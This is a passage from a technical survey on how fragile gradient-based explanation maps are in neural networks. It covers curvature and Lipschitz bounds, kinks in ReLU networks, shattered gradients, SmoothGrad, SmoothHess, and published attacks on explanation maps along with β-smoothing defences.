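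The second inequality is looser still. It gives 0.56 for $\beta=10$, even with $c=1$ and the exact limit of $\beta/4$ on the Hessian. For a real network, that limit would have to come from the product of weight norms, which the previous section showed to be enormous.

### Peak curvature and total turning

The bound fails at $\beta=100$ because the last step of the proof applies the path's peak curvature to its whole length. Most of the path is nearly straight, and about 41 of the 45 degrees of turning come from the stretch between $x_1=-0.03$ and $x_1=0.03$. If $\beta$ grows further, the peak curvature grows in proportion and the bend narrows in proportion, so the gradient still turns by 45 degrees.

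Integrating the curvature along the path, instead of using its maximum, gives the total turning of the normal. In the example, the total turning at $\beta=100$ is 0.785 radians, which equals the angle between the two gradients because the contour always bends the same way. In general, the total turning is an upper bound on the angle, because the normal can turn one way and then back.

We can therefore infer little from high curvature alone about how far the map can move. For example, the function $x_2+0.01\,\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x_1)$ with $\beta=10{,}000$ has contours that reach a curvature of about 25, more than anything in the table, but its gradient never turns by more than 0.6 degrees, however large the step. An attacker needs a bend that is both sharp enough to cross with a small perturbation and large enough in angle to rearrange the map.

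Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the upper bound falls as $\beta$ decreases, with the qualification that $C$ contains the shortest gradient length $c$, which may also change with $\beta$. They conclude that smaller values of $\beta$ "provably result in increased robustness", but this can be false for individual steps. In the example, when $x_1$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and $x_2$ falls enough to keep the output constant, the gradient turns by 7.4 degrees with $\beta=10$ but only about a thousandth of a degree with $\beta=100$, because the whole step then lies beyond the bend. Smoothing spreads the bend over a wider area, which makes the gradient more stable for inputs near the old kink and slightly less stable for inputs that were safely away from it.

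The length of the gradient matters as much as the Hessian. In the bowl from the first section, the Hessian is the same everywhere, and the contours curve more tightly near the bottom only because the gradient shrinks. An image can therefore have a fragile map even where the Hessian is modest, if the class score is almost flat there. The map then shows the direction of a very weak response, and a small change in the gradient can redirect it.

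Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that the geodesic distance can be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two images that look alike may be far apart on the surface and have very different maps. This effect also depends on curvature, so it isn't a separate cause of fragility. A shortest path on a surface bends only where the surface does (unless it runs along the edge of the patch), so it can be much longer than the straight line between its ends only if the surface bends a great deal. If $|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_S(p,q)$ is 1, a comparison with a circular arc shows that the path is at most about 4% longer than the straight line.

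### The curvature of the graph

Mehrpanah and colleagues restate the theorem for the graph of the output. They give its principal curvatures as the eigenvalues of the Hessian divided by $\sqrt{1+\|\nabla g\|^2}$, the length of the graph's normal $(-\nabla g,\,1)$.

At $x_1=0$ and $\beta=10$, the formula gives $2.5/1.5\approx1.67$ for the worked example, compared with 1.79 for the level set. The exact curvature of the graph is lower, about 1.48, because the formula doesn't account for the extra distance a step uphill covers on the graph compared with the input space. The formula is exact when the function curves only at right angles to the gradient. Otherwise, it gives an upper bound on the graph's largest curvature.

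Their version of the theorem also replaces the unit gradient with the gradient itself, and in this form it is false. On the step from $p$ to $q$ with $\beta=10$, the formula's largest value on the path is 1.67, and the distance on the graph is at most 0.225, because the contour is one available path. The claimed bound is the product of these two values, so it is at most 0.38, but the gradient changes by 0.46.

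The original proof carries over to the graph if it is applied to the graph's unit normal, but how this normal relates to the gradient depends on the slope. Where the gradient is much shorter than 1, the normal is close to $(-\nabla g,1)$, so changes in the normal roughly match changes in the gradient, including changes in its length. Where the gradient is much longer than 1, the normal is nearly parallel to the input space and depends mostly on the gradient's direction.

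The error barely affects Mehrpanah and colleagues' argument about training, because that argument concerns the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and the ordinary Hessian bound covers it. But the error does affect what a small Hessian is supposed to guarantee. A small Hessian keeps the graph's curvature small, but a level set can still bend sharply if the gradient is even smaller.

### Normalised curvature

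Dividing the Hessian's spectral norm by the gradient's length gives a bound that needs no level set at all. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, proposed this normalised curvature as a measure of how non-linear a network is. Networks that resist adversarial perturbations tend to have small gradients, and small gradients tend to come with small Hessians. The size of the Hessian alone therefore cannot tell whether such a network is closer to linear or merely has a smaller slope. (Srinivas and colleagues add a tiny constant to the divisor so that it cannot be zero.)

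Let $K$ be the largest normalised curvature of $g$, and let $\delta$ be a perturbation of length $r$. Their result is

$$\frac{\|\nabla g(x+\delta)-\nabla g(x)\|}{\|\nabla g(x)\|}\;\le\;rK\,e^{rK}.$$

The proof first follows the logarithm of the gradient's length. Along a straight line, this logarithm changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, so over a distance $r$ the gradient can grow at most by the factor $e^{rK}$. The Hessian's norm is at most $K$ times the gradient's length, which means that it never exceeds $Ke^{rK}\|\nabla g(x)\|$ on the line. Multiplying by the distance $r$ gives the bound. (The appendix prints the left side squared, but the proof supports the version without the square.)

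Integrating along the line, instead of using the largest value throughout, improves the right side to $e^{rK}-1$. This bound is the best possible, because the single-variable function $e^{Kx}$ attains it.

In the worked example with $\beta=10$, $K$ is 2.26 and the straight-line distance is 0.224. The gradient changes by 45% of its length at $p$. The published bound allows a change of up to 84%, and the integrated bound allows up to 66%. With $\beta=100$, the gradient changes by 100%, while the published bound allows nearly 80,000%.

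Srinivas and colleagues also give a simpler expression, $r$ times the normalised curvature at $x$, which assumes that $g$ is quadratic nearby. For $\beta=10$ this gives 42%, which is less than the actual change. The curvature is lower at $p$ than further along the path, so the simpler expression is an estimate and not a bound.

The proven bound is of little direct use for trained networks. Srinivas and colleagues measured an average normalised curvature of about 271 on CIFAR-100 test images for an 18-layer convolutional network with ordinary training. They used the curvature of the loss instead of a logit because, they argued, logit gradients can be independent of the model's behaviour. The maximum $K$ is at least as large as the average, and even with $K=271$ the bound on the relative change falls below 100% only for steps shorter than about 0.002.

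Normalised curvature also directly limits how far the gradient turns. The formula for $D_un$ holds in every direction, tangent or not, and shows that the unit gradient turns by at most $K$ radians per unit of distance. A step of length $r$ therefore turns it by at most $rK$ radians, without any condition on the output. In the example with $\beta=10$, this bound is 29 degrees and the actual turn is 21 degrees.

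Unlike the curvature of level sets, normalised curvature also counts bending along the gradient, as it did for the single neuron. Replacing $f$ with $e^{100f}$ leaves the contours and the unit gradient at every point unchanged, but the normalised curvature now exceeds 100 everywhere. Increasing transformations of the score, such as this one, do not change the curvature of level sets.

### Lipschitz conditions on the gradient

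A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output changes by at most some constant times the change in its input. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, use this condition as their definition of a robust explanation. An attribution $I$ is locally robust at $x$, with constant $M$ and radius $r$, if

$$\|I(x)-I(x')\|\le M\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for every }x'\text{ within distance }r\text{ of }x.$$

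It is globally robust if the same $M$ works for every pair of inputs. Unlike the geodesic theorem, this definition allows the output to change and includes changes in the map's length.

Their first theorem is meant to connect $M$ to the steepness of the network. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance near $x$, they conclude that $M$ is of the order of $L$. The proof notes that no gradient in the ball is longer than $L$, so two gradients differ by at most $2L$. It then divides by the distance from $x$ to the point $x^*$ where the ratio of change to distance is greatest:

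$$M\le\frac{2L}{\|x-x^*\|}.$$

But $x^*$ may lie arbitrarily close to $x$, which makes the right side arbitrarily large. In the worked example, the slope never exceeds $\sqrt2$ for any $\beta$, but the constant for the gradient at $x_1=0$ grows like $\beta/4$. Limiting a network's steepness therefore limits the total change in its gradient but not how suddenly the change happens. The proof also requires a continuous gradient, which rules out the ReLU networks that Wang and colleagues otherwise assume.

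For functions with second derivatives, they fall back on the first-order estimate from the previous section, which is the step length times the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue. This estimate motivated a training penalty.

Their theorem about SmoothGrad is stronger. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added. Wang and colleagues show that, if $|g|$ never exceeds $F$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, SmoothGrad is globally robust with

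$$M\le\frac{2F}{\sigma^2}.$$

The averaged gradient is the exact gradient of a blurred function, whose value at $x$ is the average of $g$ over the noise. To find the Hessian of the blurred function, one can differentiate the Gaussian density instead of $g$. The result is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^4}\,\mathbb E\big[\big((z-x)(z-x)^\top-\sigma^2 \mathrm{Id}\big)\,g(z)\big],$$

where $z$ is the noisy input and $\mathrm{Id}$ the identity matrix. Each of the two terms has a spectral norm of at most $F/\sigma^2$. No derivative of $g$ appears, so the bound holds for ReLU networks too, and it does not depend on the number of pixels.

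The condition that $g$ is bounded everywhere suits class probabilities better than logits, which in a ReLU network usually grow without limit far from the data. A probability lies between 0 and 1, and subtracting one half from it leaves the gradient unchanged, so we can take $F = 1/2$, and $M$ is at most $1/\sigma^2$. With noise of 0.1 per pixel, this bound is 100. The blurring can help even where the theorem doesn't apply. In the ReLU version of the worked example, the output is unbounded and the plain gradient turns by 45 degrees between $p$ and $q$. SmoothGrad with $\sigma=0.1$ reduces the turn to about 31 degrees.

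Wang and colleagues' upper bound for SmoothGrad is lower than their upper bound for the plain gradient when $\sigma$ exceeds $\sqrt{rF/L}$. This doesn't show that SmoothGrad is more stable on a given network, since the plain gradient may be far more stable than its bound guarantees.

Their theorem also concerns the exact average, whereas in practice SmoothGrad averages a finite number of copies, 50 in their experiments. Suppose it uses the same 50 noise vectors for every input. In the ReLU example, each copy's gradient still jumps from $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$ when its own noisy $x_1$ passes zero. The average therefore changes in jumps of one fiftieth, and for any finite $M$, a short enough step across one of these jumps violates the bound.

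## Why ReLU networks have discontinuous gradients

Most of the bounds so far require a gradient that changes continuously, but a ReLU network's gradient is constant within each patch of input space and jumps to a different value at the border of the next.

### One hidden layer

Take a network with a single hidden layer of $N$ ReLU units:

$$g(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_j\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

Unit $j$ is active when $w_j\cdot x+b_j$ is positive. An active unit adds $a_j(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$ to the output and an inactive one adds nothing, so

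$$\nabla g(x)=\sum_{j\ \text{active}}a_jw_j.$$

The input affects this sum only by determining which units are active. In a linear region, meaning a part of input space where the same units stay active, $g$ is linear and the explanation map is constant. Unit $j$ switches between active and inactive at the hyperplane $w_j\cdot x+b_j=0$, so crossing this border, or kink, adds $a_jw_j$ to the gradient or subtracts it.

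The jump in the gradient is perpendicular to the kink, since $w_j$ is perpendicular to the hyperplane. This holds for any ReLU network because the output is continuous. The linear functions on the two sides agree everywhere on the kink, so they have the same slope in every direction along the kink, and only the slope across it can differ.

The level sets of a ReLU network consist of flat pieces that meet at creases. In the ReLU version of the earlier worked example, the gradient turns by 45 degrees when a step crosses $x_1=0$, no matter how short the step is.

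### Deeper networks

In a deep network, each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_l$ (and adds biases), then sets the inactive units to zero. Setting them to zero is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix $D_l$ with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. With $L$ weight matrices and no activation after the last, the gradient is

$$\nabla g(x)^\top=W_L\,D_{L-1}W_{L-1}\cdots D_1W_1.$$

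When unit $j$ in some layer switches, one diagonal entry changes and the gradient jumps by $s_j\nabla z_j$. Here $z_j$ is the unit's value before the ReLU, and $s_j$ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to the unit's output. The jump has the same form as $a_jw_j$, but $s_j$ contains the weights of all later layers, and $\nabla z_j$ contains the weights of the unit's own layer and all earlier ones.

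For example, let $u=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$, $v=\max(0,\,2u+x_2)$ and $g=3v$, with both features positive. The output is $6x_1-3x_2$ where $x_1>x_2$, and $3x_2$ where $x_1<x_2$. When $u$ switches off, the gradient jumps from $(6,-3)$ to $(0,3)$. The difference is $3\cdot2\cdot(1,-1)$, the product of the later weights and the gradient of $x_1-x_2$. The gradient turns by 117 degrees, and the first feature's share of importance falls from two thirds to zero.

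### A zero Hessian and an infinite curvature

Inside a linear region, every second derivative is zero. The kinks between regions have no volume, so almost every image lies inside a region and has an input Hessian of zero. But at a kink, the level set's normal turns by a finite angle over zero distance, so the curvature there is infinite.

Neither value measures fragility. With a Hessian of zero, the Taylor estimate predicts that no perturbation can change the map, whether the network is fragile or stable, and the geodesic bound allows any change when the curvature is infinite.

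The path integral of the Hessian also fails, because integrating a function's rate of change recovers its total change only if the function has no jumps. For a path that crosses $K$ kinks one at a time, we need a sum instead:

$$h(x+\delta)-h(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pm\,s_k\nabla z_k,$$

with a plus sign if the unit switches on and a minus sign if it switches off. So what counts is how many kinks the perturbation crosses, how large the jumps are and how they combine. A hundred jumps, each 1% of the gradient's length, add up to 100% if they all point the same way, but only to 10% if they are at right angles to each other.

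A ReLU network can have more kinks without its gradient changing more over a given distance. Suppose a network approximates the curve $x^2/2$ with $n$ straight pieces per unit of length. Its derivative jumps by $1/n$ at each kink. A move of length $r$ crosses about $nr$ kinks, so the derivative changes by about $r$ regardless of $n$. Adding kinks makes this network behave more like a smooth function.

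### How many kinks a perturbation crosses

Early work on linear regions asked how many a network could possibly have, as a measure of what it can represent. Each region has its own pattern of active units, so $N$ units allow at most $2^N$ regions. With one hidden layer and $d$ input features, the maximum is $\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{N}{j}$, the largest number of pieces into which $N$ hyperplanes can cut the space. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a network with $M$ hidden layers of widths $n_1,\dots,n_M$, none smaller than $d$, can have at least

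$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{M-1}\left\lfloor\frac{n_i}{d}\right\rfloor^{d}\right)\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n_M}{j}$$

regions. With two features and 40 units, a single layer can produce at most 821 regions, while four layers of ten can produce at least 875,000. Their construction makes each layer fold the space, so that several parts of it land on the same values. Every border that a later layer draws then appears once in each of those parts.

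Depth gives this advantage only when the network has more units than input features. When $N\le d$, the formula for a single layer already gives $2^N$ regions, which no deeper network with $N$ units can exceed. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) derive the same condition from their own bounds in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*.

The maximum is also a poor guide to typical networks. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, describe a sawtooth function with $2^n$ teeth that a network can compute with only $3n+4$ units. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared.

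The number of kinks along a short line is the useful count for attributions. Hanin and Rolnick proved that, in a randomly initialised network, the average number of regions on a line segment is proportional to the number of units and to the segment's length, with no extra factor for depth. Along a line, the value $z_j$ of a typical unit crosses zero only a few times, so each unit adds a roughly constant number of kinks.

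They checked this on fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The number of regions along lines through the origin and a training image started close to the number of units. It dipped early in training, then recovered, and stayed within a small factor of the initial count.

There are far more regions in higher dimensions. Hanin and Rolnick found about 40,000 in part of a plane through three images of digits, for a network with 192 hidden units. For the whole input space, the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives their later bound on the expected number, which is of order $2^N$ if $N\le d$ and $(TN)^d/d!$ otherwise, where $T$ depends on the network's parameters. A perturbation follows a single line, so it crosses very few of these regions.

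The distance from an image to the nearest kink is

$$\min_j\frac{|z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla z_j(x)\|},$$

where the minimum runs over the units that affect the output. Within this distance the map cannot change at all. Hanin and Rolnick measured it at 10,000 random points and found that its average stayed between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$ throughout training. Training and test images gave similar results. Individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude.

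For 192 units, that average is between 0.002 and 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 1/255 is a step of length 0.11, more than ten times the average. But if the signs of the changes are random, the step is mostly parallel to any given kink and moves only about 0.004 towards it. Random noise of this size may therefore cross only the nearest few kinks. An attacker can reach a kink with a far smaller perturbation by moving straight towards it.

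Larger networks have far more kinks. The CIFAR-10 network that Dombrowski and colleagues trained has 98,560 units with an activation function. If the same scaling held for its ReLU version, the nearest kink would typically be around 0.00001 away, and changing a single pixel by one brightness step would move the input hundreds of times that far. This is an extrapolation, since Hanin and Rolnick tested only small, fully connected networks. If it is roughly right, practically every perturbation crosses kinks, so the gradients of such a network can be stable only if the jumps are small or cancel out.

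### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how quickly gradients at different inputs stop resembling each other. They randomly initialised networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative looked like a random walk, with similar values at neighbouring points. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, where the value at one point doesn't help predict the value at the next.

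Even the random walk is less stable than the staircase. If a step of length $r$ switches a number of units proportional to $r$, and their jumps have random signs, the typical change in the gradient is proportional to $\sqrt r$. Making the step a hundred times shorter makes the change only ten times smaller. In the limit of infinitely many units, the gradient therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant.

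The effect of depth follows from counting paths. A network's derivative is a sum over all paths from the input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every unit on it is active, and zero otherwise. With random weights, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through the paths whose units are all active at both.

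Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half of the units in each layer are active at each input and a quarter are active at both. Over $L$ layers, a share $1/2^L$ of the paths is open at one input and $1/4^L$ at both, which makes the correlation

$$\frac{1/4^L}{1/2^L}=\frac{1}{2^L}.$$

Without skip connections, the correlation between gradients is about 0.001 for ten layers. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make the correlation decay more slowly with depth. Each layer then multiplies the variance of the gradient by 2 and the covariance by 3/2, so the correlation after $L$ layers is $(3/4)^L$, or about 0.06 for ten layers.

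The decay is much slower still if the network also standardises each unit's values (batch normalisation) and multiplies what each layer adds by a factor $\rho$. The correlation then falls roughly as $1/(\rho\sqrt L)$. For a network of 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 with $\rho=0.1$ and 0.1 with $\rho=1$.

These formulas describe two unrelated inputs. An image and its perturbed copy share most of their active units, but the same counting argument applies. If a fraction $q$ of the units active at one input are also active at the other, the correlation is $q^L$ without skip connections and $((1+q)/2)^L$ with them (but without batch normalisation). With $q=0.99$ and 50 layers, the correlations are about 0.61 and 0.78. With $q=0.9$, the correlation without skip connections is only 0.005. In a deep network, a small difference in the active units can therefore produce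 a large difference in the map.

Splitting the same number of units into more layers makes the gradient's jumps larger, even though Hanin and Rolnick found that depth doesn't increase the number of kinks on a line. In a randomly initialised layer with $n$ units, about $n/2$ are active, and each carries on average $2/n$ of the gradient's squared length. When one switches off, the gradient therefore jumps by about $\sqrt{2/n}$ of its length. The jump is 2% for 4,800 units in a single layer and 10% for the same units in 24 layers of 200.

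All of this concerns untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering, and they call the effect of shattering on training an open problem. Their assumption about active units also depends on batch normalisation. Without it, units in the last layer of a plain 50-layer network tended to be active for every input or for none, and such units have no kinks among those inputs. So the theory gives a reason to expect fragile maps in deep networks without skip connections, but it doesn't measure how fragile a trained classifier's maps are.

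### Replacing ReLU with softplus

ReLU networks have no usable second derivative, so experiments that need a Hessian usually replace every ReLU with softplus, as Ghorbani and colleagues did for their attacks. The gradient then changes smoothly where it used to jump, and the Hessian measures how steeply it changes there.

The softplus Hessian depends heavily on $\beta$. In the worked example, at a distance of 0.1 from the kink, its only non-zero entry is 0.25 for $\beta=1$, 1.97 for $\beta=10$ and 0.005 for $\beta=100$, although the ReLU function's gradient has the same jump at the same distance in all three cases. With a large $\beta$, the softplus Hessian at an image is almost as uninformative as the ReLU network's Hessian, which is zero.

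A single $\beta$ also smooths different kinks over different distances. It fixes the width of each bend in terms of $z_j$, so the width in input space is about $1/(\beta\|\nabla z_j\|)$, which varies from unit to unit. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) shows the consequences on a toy problem with two features, using a ReLU network trained to reproduce $Kx_1x_2$, where $K$ is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. The mixed second derivative of this function is $K$, so a method that weights all directions equally should report the average, 2.5, at the origin. When $\beta$ was varied from 0.1 to 10,000, the softplus Hessian was near 2.5 only over a narrow range.

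### Placing the Hessian on the kinks

Dombrowski and colleagues keep the ReLU and change what counts as a second derivative. The derivative of ReLU is a step from 0 to 1. As the derivative of that step they use the Dirac delta, $\delta(z)$, which is zero everywhere except at $z=0$ and has an integral of 1. For one hidden layer, the Hessian becomes

$$H(x)=\sum_j a_j\,w_jw_j^\top\,\delta(w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

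The Hessian has no finite value on a kink, but the path bound uses it only inside an integral. Integrating the Hessian along a path gives $\pm a_jw_j$ for each crossing, which matches the jump from the direct calculation.

Their toy network is $\max(0,w_1\cdot x)+\max(0,w_2\cdot x)$, with $w_1=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $w_2=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. A path along which the output is constant can start where only the second unit is active, pass through a region where both are, and end where only the first is. The gradient changes from $w_2$ to $w_1+w_2$ and then to $w_1$. It turns by 45 degrees each time a unit switches on or off, and the difference between its final and initial values has length $\sqrt2$.

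For a deep network, they bound the change by the weights. If $P$ is the product of the Frobenius norms of all the weight matrices and the path crosses $K$ kinks, their theorem gives

$$\|h(x)-h(x+\delta)\|^2\le K\,P^2.$$

The proof adds the squared lengths of the jumps, which is not valid in general, because the squared length of a sum of jumps in the same direction is larger than the sum of their squared lengths. The inequality still holds because each path through the network is either open or closed at each of the two inputs, so the two gradients cannot differ by more than $P$, however many kinks lie between the inputs. In the toy network, $P^2$ is 4, so the theorem bounds the squared change by 8 and the simpler argument bounds it by 4. The actual squared change is 2.

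So once a perturbation crosses one kink, counting the kinks doesn't improve this bound. The bound does show that small weights limit the jumps, but like the Hessian bound it multiplies weight norms, which makes it far too loose for a real network. Adding up the lengths of the actual jumps, $\|s_k\nabla z_k\|$, could give a sharper bound, but that would require finding every kink on the path.

### Blurring the output

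Torop and colleagues smooth the network's output instead of its units. They take the Hessian of the blurred function whose gradient is SmoothGrad's map. Averaging the network's own Hessians over noisy copies of the input would give zero, because each of them is zero. Their method, SmoothHess, uses only gradients:

$$H_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[\eta\,\nabla g(x+\eta)^\top\big],$$

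where $\eta$ is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per feature. If the gradient is larger on one side of a kink, noise towards that side coincides with a larger gradient, and the average picks up the correlation.

For a single kink at distance $t$ with a jump of length 1, the blurred Hessian has norm $\phi(t/\sigma)/\sigma$, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. This is the delta from the previous method, spread over a distance of about $\sigma$. At $t=0.1$ the norm is 0.40 for $\sigma=1$, 2.42 for $\sigma=0.1$ and practically zero for $\sigma=0.01$. The result still depends on a chosen scale, but this scale is a distance in input space and is the same for every kink. On the four-quadrant problem, SmoothHess gave about 2.5 for every $\sigma$ above roughly 0.06.

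Torop and colleagues also used such derivatives to predict a logit at points near an image, and measured the mean squared error. For an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, within a radius of 0.25, the error was 0.30 with the plain gradient, 0.013 with SmoothGrad, and 0.001 with SmoothGrad and SmoothHess together. The error with the softplus gradient and Hessian was 0.002, although they tried over a hundred values of $\beta$ and only three of $\sigma$. The plain gradient's large error suggests that the slope at a single point is often a poor guide to the slope around it, as one would expect if many kinks lie nearby.

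SmoothHess measures how fast SmoothGrad's map changes but does not capture the jumps in the plain gradient, which remain however small $H_\sigma$ is. It also takes a lot of computation, because the full matrix has $d^2$ entries, or more than 20 billion for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph.

### Using log-probabilities

Softmax is smooth and curved, so the logarithm of a class probability has a non-zero Hessian even inside a linear region. Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the logits, $p$ the list of class probabilities and $k$ the predicted class. The log-probability is the logit of class $k$ minus the logarithm of the sum of all exponentiated logits, and its gradient is

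$$\nabla\log p_k=J^\top(e_k-p),$$

where $e_k$ has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. Inside a linear region $J$ is constant, so only $p$ changes with the input, at the rate $(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)J$. The Hessian is therefore

$$\nabla^2\log p_k=-J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J.$$

In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) derived this formula for the cross-entropy loss (minus the log-probability) to study whether saliency maps should take second derivatives into account. They proved that, for confident predictions among many classes, the Hessian has approximately rank one and its main direction is nearly parallel to the gradient, so including it hardly changes the map. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the maps with and without the Hessian were similar for confident predictions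 but could differ considerably for others.

As the probability of the predicted class approaches 1, $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ approaches zero and the Hessian vanishes. The gradient vanishes too, so the map doesn't necessarily become stable. With two classes, let $v$ be the difference between the gradients of the two logits and $p_1$ the probability of the predicted class. The gradient of that class's log-probability is $(1-p_1)v$, and the Hessian is $-p_1(1-p_1)vv^\top$. If $v$ has length 10, raising $p_1$ from 0.9 to 0.999 reduces the Hessian's norm from 9 to 0.1, but the normalised curvature rises from 9 to almost 10.

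Even the normalised curvature is misleading here. With two classes, the gradient is always parallel to $v$, so the rescaled map is constant inside each linear region, as it was for the single neuron. The map changes only at kinks, where $J$ jumps, and the formula omits these. Singla and colleagues ignore the kinks because they have no volume. This is reasonable for computing a derivative at one image, but a perturbation moves the image across them.

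With three or more classes, the map can also change direction inside a region as the relative probabilities of the other classes change, and the Hessian captures this effect. But two networks with the same $J$ and the same probabilities at an image have the same Hessian there, even if only one of them has a kink close to the image.

### GELU and transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, commonly use smooth activations such as GELU, which is $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. GELU has no kinks, so a network built from it has a well-defined Hessian, and its level sets are smooth wherever the gradient is not zero. Dombrowski and colleagues' bound on the Hessian also applies to GELU, whose first and second derivatives are at most about 1.13 and 0.80 in absolute value. Softplus has the same limit on its second derivative when $\beta$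 is about 3.2.

As with softplus, large weights can sharpen the bend. The function $\mathrm{GELU}(cz)/c$ approaches ReLU as $c$ grows, and its largest second derivative is $0.80\,c$. A unit with large incoming weights can therefore change the gradient almost as suddenly as a ReLU unit. The Hessian at an image then describes changes in the gradient only over distances shorter than the width of the nearest sharp bends.

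The bound applies to fully connected networks. Transformers also contain attention layers, which multiply values computed from the input by each other, and normalisation layers, which divide by such values. Both add curvature that doesn't come from the activation function, so a transformer would have a non-zero Hessian even if it used ReLU instead of GELU. SmoothHess requires only that a function's rate of change is bounded, so in principle it also covers smooth networks that meet this condition.

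## Experiments that smooth a network after training

The bound $\beta C$ from the geodesic theorem shrinks as $\beta$ falls, so a smoother network should have steadier explanations. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this in 2019 without retraining. They copied a trained ReLU network, replaced the copy's ReLUs with softplus, and computed the explanation on the copy, while the original network still made the predictions. They call this β-smoothing. The weights stay fixed, so they cannot grow to cancel the effect of a smaller $\beta$, as they could during training.

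### Copying another image's map

To have something to repair, Dombrowski and colleagues first built an attack that gives an image whatever explanation the attacker wants. For each attack they drew two photographs from ImageNet at random. The explanation of one became the target map $h^t$, and they altered the other photograph, $x$, until its own explanation matched. With $G$ for the vector of all the network's outputs and $x'$ for the altered image, they minimised

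$$\|h(x')-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|G(x')-G(x)\|^2$$

by gradient descent, clipping $x'$ to valid pixel values after each step. The number $\gamma$ sets how much weight the attack puts on keeping the output constant. No term limits the size of the perturbation, although it turned out to be hardly visible.

The attack needs second derivatives, so Dombrowski and colleagues ran it on a softplus network. For most explanation methods, they raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the attack, which brought the network progressively closer to the ReLU original. They then tested the finished image on the ReLU network.

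The attacks covered 100 images for each of six explanation methods on VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network. The methods were the gradient, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and Pattern Attribution, which runs ordinary backpropagation with the weights multiplied by learned patterns. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods. In one example, a manipulated photograph of a dog produced an explanation map like that of a photograph of a cat. Every image kept its predicted class, and the median change in the output was on the order of $10^{-3}$. The attack on the gradient worked about as well on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

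Because the output stays almost constant, a change in the prediction can't explain the new maps. But we can't conclude from the attack alone that curvature is the cause.

### Undoing the manipulation

Dombrowski and colleagues next recomputed the explanations of the manipulated images with smaller and smaller $\beta$. For all six methods, the maps gradually came to resemble the original explanation instead of the target. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

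Recovery is a fairly easy test, because the attacker had tuned the perturbation to the kinks of the unsmoothed network and there was no particular reason for it to work on the smoothed one. An attacker who knows about the smoothing would attack the smoothed explanation directly, so Dombrowski and colleagues did that too, with $\beta=0.8$. Again for all six methods, the attacked maps matched their targets less well than they did without smoothing. The changes to the images were about as visible as before, or slightly more visible, so smaller perturbations do not explain the difference.

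The attack on the smoothed maps was stronger in one respect than the attack on the plain ones, because a softplus explanation has second derivatives of its own and the attacker needs no substitute network. But the attack on the smoothed gradient ran for 500 steps with a learning rate of 0.00025, compared with 1,500 steps and 0.001 for the plain gradient. A smoother problem may need fewer steps, but a longer attack might also have got closer to its target. The settings for LRP were the same in both cases and smoothing helped there as well, so the shorter attack is less likely to account for the whole difference.

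The comparison also measures only how close the map came to the target. A map can miss its target and still change a lot, and an attacker who only wants to make the explanation wrong has an easier task than one who wants to produce a specific map.

The experiments confirm the prediction that stability rises as $\beta$ falls. The recovery test shows a gradual rise across many values of $\beta$, while the direct attacks compare the plain methods only against $\beta=0.8$.

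SmoothGrad resisted direct attacks about as well as β-smoothing did, but it requires more computation. β-smoothing takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad takes one of each for every noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50 copies.

### SmoothGrad and softplus for a single unit

A proof by Dombrowski and colleagues partly explains why SmoothGrad and β-smoothing give similar results. For a network of one ReLU unit, $g(x)=\max(0,\,w\cdot x)$, the two methods give the same result if SmoothGrad's noise has the right distribution.

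The gradient of this unit is $w$ where $w\cdot x$ is positive and zero where it is negative. Subtract a noise vector $\epsilon$ from the input, and let $e$ be the component of $\epsilon$ in the direction of $w$. The unit is then active exactly when $\|w\|\,e<w\cdot x$. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over the noise, so its map is $w$ times the probability of that event:

$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla g(x-\epsilon)\big]=w\;P\!\left(e<\frac{w\cdot x}{\|w\|}\right).$$

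Now suppose that $e$ follows the logistic distribution with density

$$p_\beta(e)=\frac{\beta}{(e^{\beta e/2}+e^{-\beta e/2})^2}$$

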